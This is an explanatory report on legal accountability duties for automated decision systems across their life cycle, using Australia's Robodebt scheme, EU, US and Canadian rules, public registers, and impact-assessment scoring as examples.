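# Accountability duties for automated decision systems from design to monitoring, and the gaps in their enforcement

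## What automated decision systems are and why each stage is regulated

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person by producing a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, banks use them to set credit limits, and welfare agencies use them to calculate payments or select claims for investigation. Since the late 2010s, legislators and government departments, mostly in Europe and North America, have set duties for the organisations that build and run this software. Some duties apply before coding begins, and others apply years after the system goes into use.

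Automated decision systems need not use artificial intelligence or make the final decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, notes that such systems predate AI and that some only calculate a rate of payment from a formula. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any automated process that produces information on which a human decision-maker relies, in whole or in part. The strictest rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are narrower and cover only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

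The developer is the organisation that builds or sells a system (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"), and the deployer is the organisation that makes decisions with it. If a retailer screens job applicants with a CV-ranking tool bought from a software firm, the software firm is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. One organisation can be both. Amazon built a recruiting algorithm for its own use and, according to press reports that Cobbe and colleagues cite, shut it down because it discriminated against women. Cobbe and colleagues also cite Apple Card, a credit card that regulators investigated after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher limits than women. The deployer was Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. In public benefits, the best-documented case is Australia's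 Robodebt scheme, which a government department designed and ran itself.

A system's life cycle consists of design, testing, release, operation, change and retirement. For the retailer's CV tool, design includes deciding what counts as a good applicant. Release is when the tool starts processing real applications, and a change might be the vendor retraining the model on last year's hires.

### Accountability as a relation

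In this field, accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, judge the conduct and impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues take this definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, whose model Maranke Wieringa adapted to algorithms. Bovens classified accountability relationships by who sits in the forum: elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, or civil society and the people affected. Different forums find different accounts useful. For example, a court assigning liability for a harm needs different documents than a bank's own compliance team does.

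On this definition, publishing its source code does not by itself make a company accountable. Someone must also be able to use the information and act on what they find. Often people do not even get the information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a program calculated rental subsidies, because an outside company had supplied the program and intellectual property law protected it.

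### What went wrong with Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt-recovery programme known as Robodebt. The software took the income a person's employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of a period, often a whole financial year. It then compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight when claiming benefits. If the averaged figure was too high for the benefit paid, and the person did not explain the difference, the department raised a debt.

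Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. The tax office records $13,000 of income for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it finds $500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

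The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), gave slightly lower figures of A$1.751 billion in debts written off and A$746 million repaid.

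The trouble started at the design stage. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015 a minute to ministers repeated that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that it needed none. Its drafters had left out any mention of averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

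The design also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment and asking employers for details where necessary. The new scheme took in 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. No one consulted outside welfare groups about how the scheme would affect recipients.

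The department did little testing before release and ignored the results it had. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted responded. The system averaged the income of those who didn't, so the department could have expected most cases to end in a debt based on averaging. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 the department went from a trial group of around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, although the software still had known faults. It sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when employers' names failed to match. User testing of the screens that recipients had to fill in was scheduled for 2017, after the rollout had begun.

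Evidence of harm emerged within months of the system starting. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. The government continued the programme for nearly three more years, extending it to later tax years.

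Several forums could have stopped the scheme, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines the conduct of federal agencies, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Social Services officials first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and held back the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 advice with an explanation that the Commission found to be untrue. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in each case but continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman had received a false account, while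 the tribunal understood the problem but could impose consequences only one case at a time.

An honest legal review of Robodebt in early 2015 might have been enough by itself, since the central flaw was in the plan from the beginning. The argument for later checks is that officials got around the early one, and that by January 2017 the pilots, the complaints and the department's own statistics all pointed to the same fault, even without the lawyers' advice. Robodebt's averaging rule was as wrong in 2015 as in 2019, so the case cannot show how a system that works well at release gets worse afterwards.

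Compensating the scheme's victims has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds, and the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The government gave the Royal Commission, which could compel evidence, more than 958,000 documents. Many of those that became public had not emerged in the class action. Claimants used them to reopen the case, alleging that officials knew the scheme was illegal or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, without a trial of that allegation. The money also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected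 start of individually assessed payments.

### Australia's slow reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people affected would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their systems in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government agreed to consider a framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

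The next public step came on 20 July 2026, when six ministers and assistant ministers listed a framework for automated decisions within federal agencies as one of five priorities (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Attorney-General Michelle Rowland leads the work. Industry minister Tim Ayres said the aim was transparency and a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The announcement contains no draft rules or date. Fraser (2026) was unimpressed, writing in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* that most of the list consisted of old initiatives, that this one dated from the Commission's 2023 report, and that the government had meanwhile abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI across the economy.

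Some narrower rules already exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system which itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. Such a rule would have presented Robodebt's designers with the question of whether legislation authorised the system to make decisions, which is separate from whether averaging was lawful. From 10 December 2026, organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that this requirement can apply to ordinary software, even when a person makes the final decision.

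A private bill that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced on 7 September 2026 would go much further. According to a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require federal agencies to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and ensure that a human can override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman audit functions.

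### Where the life-cycle idea came from

Proposals for duties throughout a system's life predate the Australian inquiry. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published a framework by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker for algorithmic impact assessments in public agencies. Before acquiring a system, an agency would study its likely effects, disclose the plan and take public comments. Outside researchers would have access to track the effects over time, and people could challenge decisions.

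Members of the US Congress tried to extend the idea to private companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill from Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess their high-risk systems. The 2022 version called for assessments before and after deployment, with summary reports to the Commission. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed any version.

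Cobbe and colleagues came at the problem from English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision does not usually ask whether the outcome was right. It looks at the process: whether the official considered the relevant information, left out the irrelevant, and avoided even the appearance of bias. They proposed making automated decisions "reviewable" in the same sense, in the private sector as well as the public. Their framework has four stages:

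- commissioning, which covers procurement, the definition of the problem and impact assessment;
- model building, from collecting data to testing the trained model;
- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and consequences;
- investigation, by audit and disclosure.

At every stage, the organisation keeps records suited to the forum likely to need them. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Keeping and disclosing everything would defeat the purpose, because too many records can hinder a forum as much as too few.

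They were criticising the large body of research on explaining the inner workings of machine-learning models. Problems with a decision, they argued, often originate outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in bad assumptions about the people it will be applied to. Robodebt supports this argument. Its arithmetic was simple, although the debt notices never set it out, and the important evidence was in a piece of legal advice, a Cabinet proposal and the response rate of a pilot. But the case also shows a limit of the framework, which is that good record-keeping does not by itself give anyone the legal power to demand the records. Most of the damning records existed all along, but they stayed in departmental files until an inquiry with that power demanded them.

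### The main laws

Legislators have since adopted different combinations of parts of the life-cycle idea. Most of the practical experience comes, or will soon come, from seven instruments. The AI Act and the GDPR are EU regulations. Canada's directive and the US memo M-25-21, from the White House budget office, are instructions from a government to its own departments. The other three are state or city rules.

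| Instrument | Whom it binds | Stages it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, public and private | Design, testing, release, operation and substantial modification | In force since August 2024; main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Assessment before risky processing; notice; safeguards for solely automated decisions | Applicable since May 2018 |
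| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of systems used in consequential decisions | Developer's documentation; notice at use; explanation and human review after an adverse decision | Enacted in 2026 to replace a 2024 act; effective January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Bias audit in the year before use; notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
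| California's rules on automated decisions | Employers, under civil-rights rules; larger businesses, under privacy rules | Record-keeping in employment; risk assessment, notice, opt-out and access under the privacy rules | Employment rules in force since October 2025; privacy rules since January 2026, with duties specific to automated decisions from January 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Impact assessment and testing before release; notice, explanation, monitoring and recourse | In force since 2019, with later amendments |
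| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Testing and impact assessment before use; monitoring, human oversight and appeal | Issued April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the required practices |

The coverage is patchy. The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions, so a bank or employer's specific duties depend on the state or city, alongside older discrimination and credit law. New York City's law applies only to hiring and promotion, and its yearly audit assesses a system at a single point in time. The Colorado and EU dates were postponed after disputes over cost and readiness.

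### A benefits agency in numbers

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 5,000 claims a month. It uses a model bought from a software company to score each claim, and the model flags 500 for investigation. Investigators conclude that the agency wrongly paid 40 per cent of the flagged claims. So 200 of the flags are correct, and the other 300 claimants are investigated each month although their payments were right. The model's precision, the share of its flags that prove correct, is 40 per cent.

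Precision leaves out the other 4,500 claims. Nobody has investigated those, so the agency has no ground truth, or known correct answers, to check the model's output against. If 2 per cent of them are wrong, the model misses 90 bad payments and catches 200 out of 290, or 69 per cent. If 10 per cent are wrong, it misses 450 and catches 200 out of 650, or 31 per cent. The agency's monthly report would show 500 flags and 40 per cent precision in both cases.

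## Deciding which systems are covered and listing them

Before any of these duties can apply, an organisation has to find the automated decision systems it uses and work out which laws cover them. The systems can be awkward to find, since the retailer's CV-ranking tool may be one feature of a larger recruitment package, and a benefits agency's scoring formula may be in a spreadsheet that one team maintains. Deciding whether a law covers a system is more contentious, because most of these laws leave the initial decision to the organisation that would have to carry out the duties.

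Whether a system is covered depends partly on the kind of software it uses. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, criticised a New Jersey bill that covered any computational process that "facilitates human decision-making". Read literally, that includes software that counts cars so that a highway authority can close lanes. Narrower definitions can exclude too much. New York City's hiring law covers only tools that use machine learning or similar techniques, and the EU's AI Act leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. Both would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging formula. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is not limited to particular kinds of software. Colorado's definition is also wide, covering any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision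 about an individual, though it exempts calculators and some spreadsheets.

The rest of the answer depends on how much the output matters to the decision, and here the wording of the laws differs most.

### Four tests of influence

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, and the person affected can generally demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The obvious way for an organisation to avoid these rules is to add an employee at the end of the process.

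In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would create a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The court did not define "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

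New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three alternative meanings given to that phrase by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, if it gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or if it uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the score and four other criteria a weight of 20 per cent each is therefore not covered, but it would be if it raised the score's weight to 24 per cent and cut the others to 19.

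The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers systems that "materially influence" decisions in seven domains, including employment, lending, insurance and public benefits. A system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, though not necessarily the most important one, and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act excludes clerical uses and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a benefits agency that scores claims for investigation could argue that its model is exempt.

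Under the EU AI Act, coverage depends mainly on what the developer intends the system to be used for. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3) lets a developer declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports four grounds for doing so: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. According to the law firm Freshfields, one ground is enough.

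The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives work performance, reliability and behaviour as examples. The European Commission gave an official reading of these provisions in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission considers that a high-risk tool stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. That person's role can still help show that the tool's task is procedural or preparatory. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft, the exemptions should also be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

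### One ranking tool under the four tests

Suppose the retailer receives 500 applications for a job in its New York office, and its tool scores each CV and ranks the applicants. In one version, the recruiter reads the top 20 applications and the retailer rejects everyone else. In the other, she sees the scores but reads all 500 applications. The table shows the likely result under each test, assuming the retailer also runs this process in Colorado and the EU.

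| Test | Recruiter reads only the top 20 | Recruiter reads every application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" | Covered, for the 480 whom nobody read | Not covered if she really decides; arguable if she nearly always follows the score |
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her |
| Colorado, "materially influence" (from January 2027) | Covered | Probably covered |
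| EU AI Act, high-risk list (from December 2027) | High-risk | High-risk |

When the recruiter stops at 20, all four tests give the same result because no person takes part in rejecting the other 480 and only the score counts against them.

The tests give different results when a recruiter reads each application in full. Under the GDPR, the decision is human if the recruiter weighs each application, but not if they glance at each CV and then follow the score, because European data protection authorities disregard token involvement. The SCHUFA judgment may also help an applicant here. It concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it applies more clearly when the vendor runs the tool and sends the retailer the results than when the retailer runs the software itself.

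In New York, whether the system is covered depends on how much weight the score carries, which may be written only in an internal hiring guide or known only to the recruiter. In Colorado, the retailer's best argument would be that the recruiter would have chosen the same people without the ranking, so it did not affect the outcome. That may be true, and the retailer could test it by hiding the scores for half of its vacancies and comparing the shortlists, but a rejected applicant could not run that test.

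The result under the AI Act is the same in both versions because a tool that scores people's suitability for a job profiles them, which rules out the exemption. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise advises employers that a tool which materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. One example in the draft guidelines, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, describes ranking tools whose scores are "the primary input for decision making", and a vendor might argue that its customers treat the scores as secondary. That argument looks weak because the profiling exception is in the act itself, while the example comes from a draft.

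A New York employer can move out of scope by giving a score less weight, without changing the software. This is sometimes good, since a score with less weight does less damage when it is wrong. But the employer can also rewrite the hiring guide while recruiters keep using the score as before. The AI Act mostly prevents deployers from avoiding coverage this way, but Article 6(3) gives developers some discretion over scope.

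### The EU exemption after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new text of Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds paragraphs about the safety components of products and leaves the Article 6(3) exemption unchanged. Under the original act, a developer that declared a listed system not to be high-risk still had to enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that duty, but the Parliament and the member states' governments kept it. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

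The shortened entry no longer requires the developer to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is on the market. It still names the developer and the system, describes the intended purpose and identifies which of the four grounds the developer relies on. The developer must also document its full assessment before release, and national authorities can request it.

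EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital-rights groups and its allies, welcomed the decision to keep the register but objected to the cuts. The groups argued that without a register even regulators would not have known whose assessments to request, and that the shortened version will make it harder for researchers and affected people to judge whether a classification is right. The complaint seems fair. An entry might describe a product as "software for organising job applications" and claim the preparatory-task ground. A reader could not tell whether the product sorts applications by date, which might justify the exemption, or by predicted performance, which would not. A regulator could find out by requesting the assessment, but only if something prompted it to do so.

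Nobody yet knows how freely developers will use the exemption, because the classification rules for the listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi warns that this rewards developers for releasing products before the deadline.

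### What 155 students found in New York

New York City has no register of employers that consider themselves exempt from Local Law 144. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law need not tell anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. Covered employers must tell candidates that they use the tool and publish a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers met these requirements.

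The researchers recruited 155 students from a large lecture class at Cornell University and trained them to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students looked up 391 employers. The researchers had drawn these at random from a list mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then checked all the students' findings, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything missed.

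| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, but the figures do not support that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

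- the employer does not use such a tool;
- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool is out of scope;
- it accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and is withholding it to reduce its legal risk;
- it sends the notice to applicants by email or post;
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are violations and others are lawful, so an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the rule or is not subject to it. The researchers call this "null compliance."

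The study does not establish how many employers use a covered tool, so it cannot show what share of them published an audit. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published one. Assuming all 14 used covered tools, the share would be half if 28 employers in the group used such tools, and 7 per cent if 200 did. Even that assumption is uncertain, since one employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. The sample also leans towards employers of graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

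The employers' replies show how much depends on self-classification. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. That may be a real effect of the law that a count of published audits would miss.

The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and US regulators start to suspect discrimination when it falls below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits did. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result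 can be rational, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

A regulator with the power to inspect hiring records could settle many of these cases. But the city's department relies on complaints, and applicants who do not know that a tool exists are unlikely to complain about it. The state comptroller has since criticised the department's enforcement.

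### Public registers and what they miss

Governments could avoid the problem for their own systems by listing them all, but New York's experience suggests that they often do not know what they have. In 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of AI in four state agencies. He found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving-licence applications. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the state's AI policy, although the state's technology office had determined that it was not exempt. This was another case of self-classification, but auditors could detect it because they had access to the agency.

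DiNapoli's office audited New York City in 2023 and later checked its progress. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations as of April 2026. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its annual list of algorithmic tools, published in March 2026, was the longest so far, though a longer list may reflect either better reporting or more tools. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced little else.

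National registers have similar gaps. Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, chiefly those that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. In the Netherlands, government bodies told the national Court of Audit in 2024 that they were using or trying out 433 AI systems, about 5 per cent of which were in the public algorithm register. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, which left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

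Each count reflects a single point in time, and registers can grow quickly. The Dutch figure is the most informative because it compares the register with a separate count of systems, although that count also came from the agencies themselves. An inventory limited to AI can also miss simple formulas, which can do as much harm as trained models, so it might never have included Robodebt.

### What a usable entry contains

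An entry is useful if someone outside the organisation can use it to tell whether the system affected a particular decision and whether the organisation has classified the system correctly. "AI-assisted recruitment software" is too vague for either. A better entry for the retailer's tool would give the product's name and version, the vendor, the retailer's department that uses it, and the dates when use began and ended. It would record that the software ranks applicants for office jobs from their CVs, and that recruiters normally read only the top 20. It would also list the kinds of personal data involved, link to any impact assessment or audit, and name a contact for questions and complaints.

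The part about the top 20 matters most for coverage, and a product description usually leaves it out. Where an organisation believes a law does not apply, the entry should give the reason in a sentence or two, such as "recruiters read every application and the score counts for 10 per cent". A regulator could then check that specific claim, and a former recruiter could contradict it if it were false. The EU removed similar information from its public entries in 2026.

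Fuller entries carry risks and take more staff time. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that public disclosures can expose trade secrets or help people attack a system. A benefits agency has good reason not to publish the exact score that triggers a fraud investigation, but it could still disclose that it scores claims, what data it uses and what happens to claimants after they are flagged. To save staff time, an agency with hundreds of minor tools could reasonably give most of them a line each and keep the full entry for systems that affect people's jobs, money or care, as long as it also publishes the short list so that a system wrongly labelled as minor stays visible.

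## Assessing harm before a system is built or bought

Once an organisation knows that a law covers its system, its first duty is usually to write an impact assessment, a study of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The idea comes from environmental law, which since 1970 has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before committing to them. Early assessment matters for software too, because an agency can change a system's purpose or drop the idea much more easily before it has signed a contract, paid a vendor and promised savings to a minister.

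### The procedure

The laws differ in detail, but a full assessment follows roughly the same steps everywhere. The benefits agency with 5,000 claims a month, for example, would go through them while still considering the model that would flag 500 of those claims.

The agency starts by writing down its purpose and the alternatives. "Use AI against fraud" is too vague, but "find more wrong payments with the same number of investigators" lets the agency ask what else would achieve it. One alternative is to investigate 500 claims chosen at random. If 290 of the month's 5,000 claims are wrong, a random sample would catch about 29 of them, and if 650 are wrong, about 65. The model should catch 200 with the same number of investigations, and it would investigate 300 innocent people rather than 435 or more. But if a confusing question on the claim form causes half the errors, the model might not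 beat rewriting that question.

The agency next lists what data the model would use, where the data came from and who would be scored. The people listed include groups whose records tend to look odd for innocent reasons, such as people with irregular earnings. The agency then lists the possible harms.

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators examine a correct claim | About 300 a month | Low if payments continue, high if they stop | Keep paying until an investigator finds an error |
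| An investigator trusts the flag and wrongly demands repayment | 6 a month, if it happens in 2 per cent of those 300 cases | High | A second officer checks the evidence before the agency raises a debt |
| The model flags people with irregular earnings too often | Unknown before testing | High | Test by group before release, and make the purchase depend on the result |
| People entitled to benefits stop claiming for fear of investigation | Unknown | High, and hard to see in the agency's own data | Ask claimants and welfare groups, and track withdrawn claims |

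Some organisations multiply likelihood by severity to get a single risk score for each harm. This helps them rank a long list, but 300 minor intrusions can get the same score as six false debts, even though the two harms need different safeguards.

The agency should consult claimants and their representatives while the design can still change. They are the most likely to know about the harm in the last row, and Robodebt's designers never asked them. After choosing safeguards, the agency names a senior official who signs the assessment and has the power to refuse approval. It then publishes the result and sets a date for review. If the agency is buying the model, it also needs the vendor to answer questions about training data and tests before it signs the contract, because the vendor has less reason to answer afterwards.

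### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has turned this procedure into an online form that produces a score. Federal departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. The version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat, which serves the cabinet committee in charge of federal administration, maintains the form and oversees compliance. Departments fill in the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and publish the second set of answers on the government's open-data portal.

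The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Officials must state whether they considered alternatives without automation and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. They must identify the clients who will suffer most from it, rate the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone, and say whether they checked for variables that could stand in for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A department that does not consult the clients most affected must explain why. Officials must also say whether the project needs new policy or legal authority. That question would have been difficult for Robodebt's designers, but they had told Cabinet that the system needed no new legislation and could have given the same answer on the form.

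Earlier versions of the form asked for less detail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, and criticised yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were "very high", for leaving no room to elaborate. The current form has dropped that question and requires a description of the model and the reasons for choosing it. The question about alternatives followed the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which found that the rules did not adequately cover departments' reasons for automating. Officials in charge of the form call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

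Each answer to a risk question can add points to the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169. Answers about safeguards add to a separate mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 or more), it takes 15 per cent off its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV above that.

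Suppose the benefits agency is a Canadian federal department that scores every claimant and uses personal information from several sources. The totals in the last column are invented but plausible.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
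| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

A score of 90 points is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the agency has 61 mitigation points, the system stays at that level. With 62, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II.

That single point matters because the level determines what the department must do next. The table follows the Secretariat's requirements from November 2024, set out in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) during the latest review of the directive.

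| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside peer review, published at least in summary | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Study of effects on different population groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human role | Quality checks and power to override | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
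| Training for staff | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The draft also required a plain-language notice to clients at every level. The 2023 version of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had required neither notice nor training at Level I.

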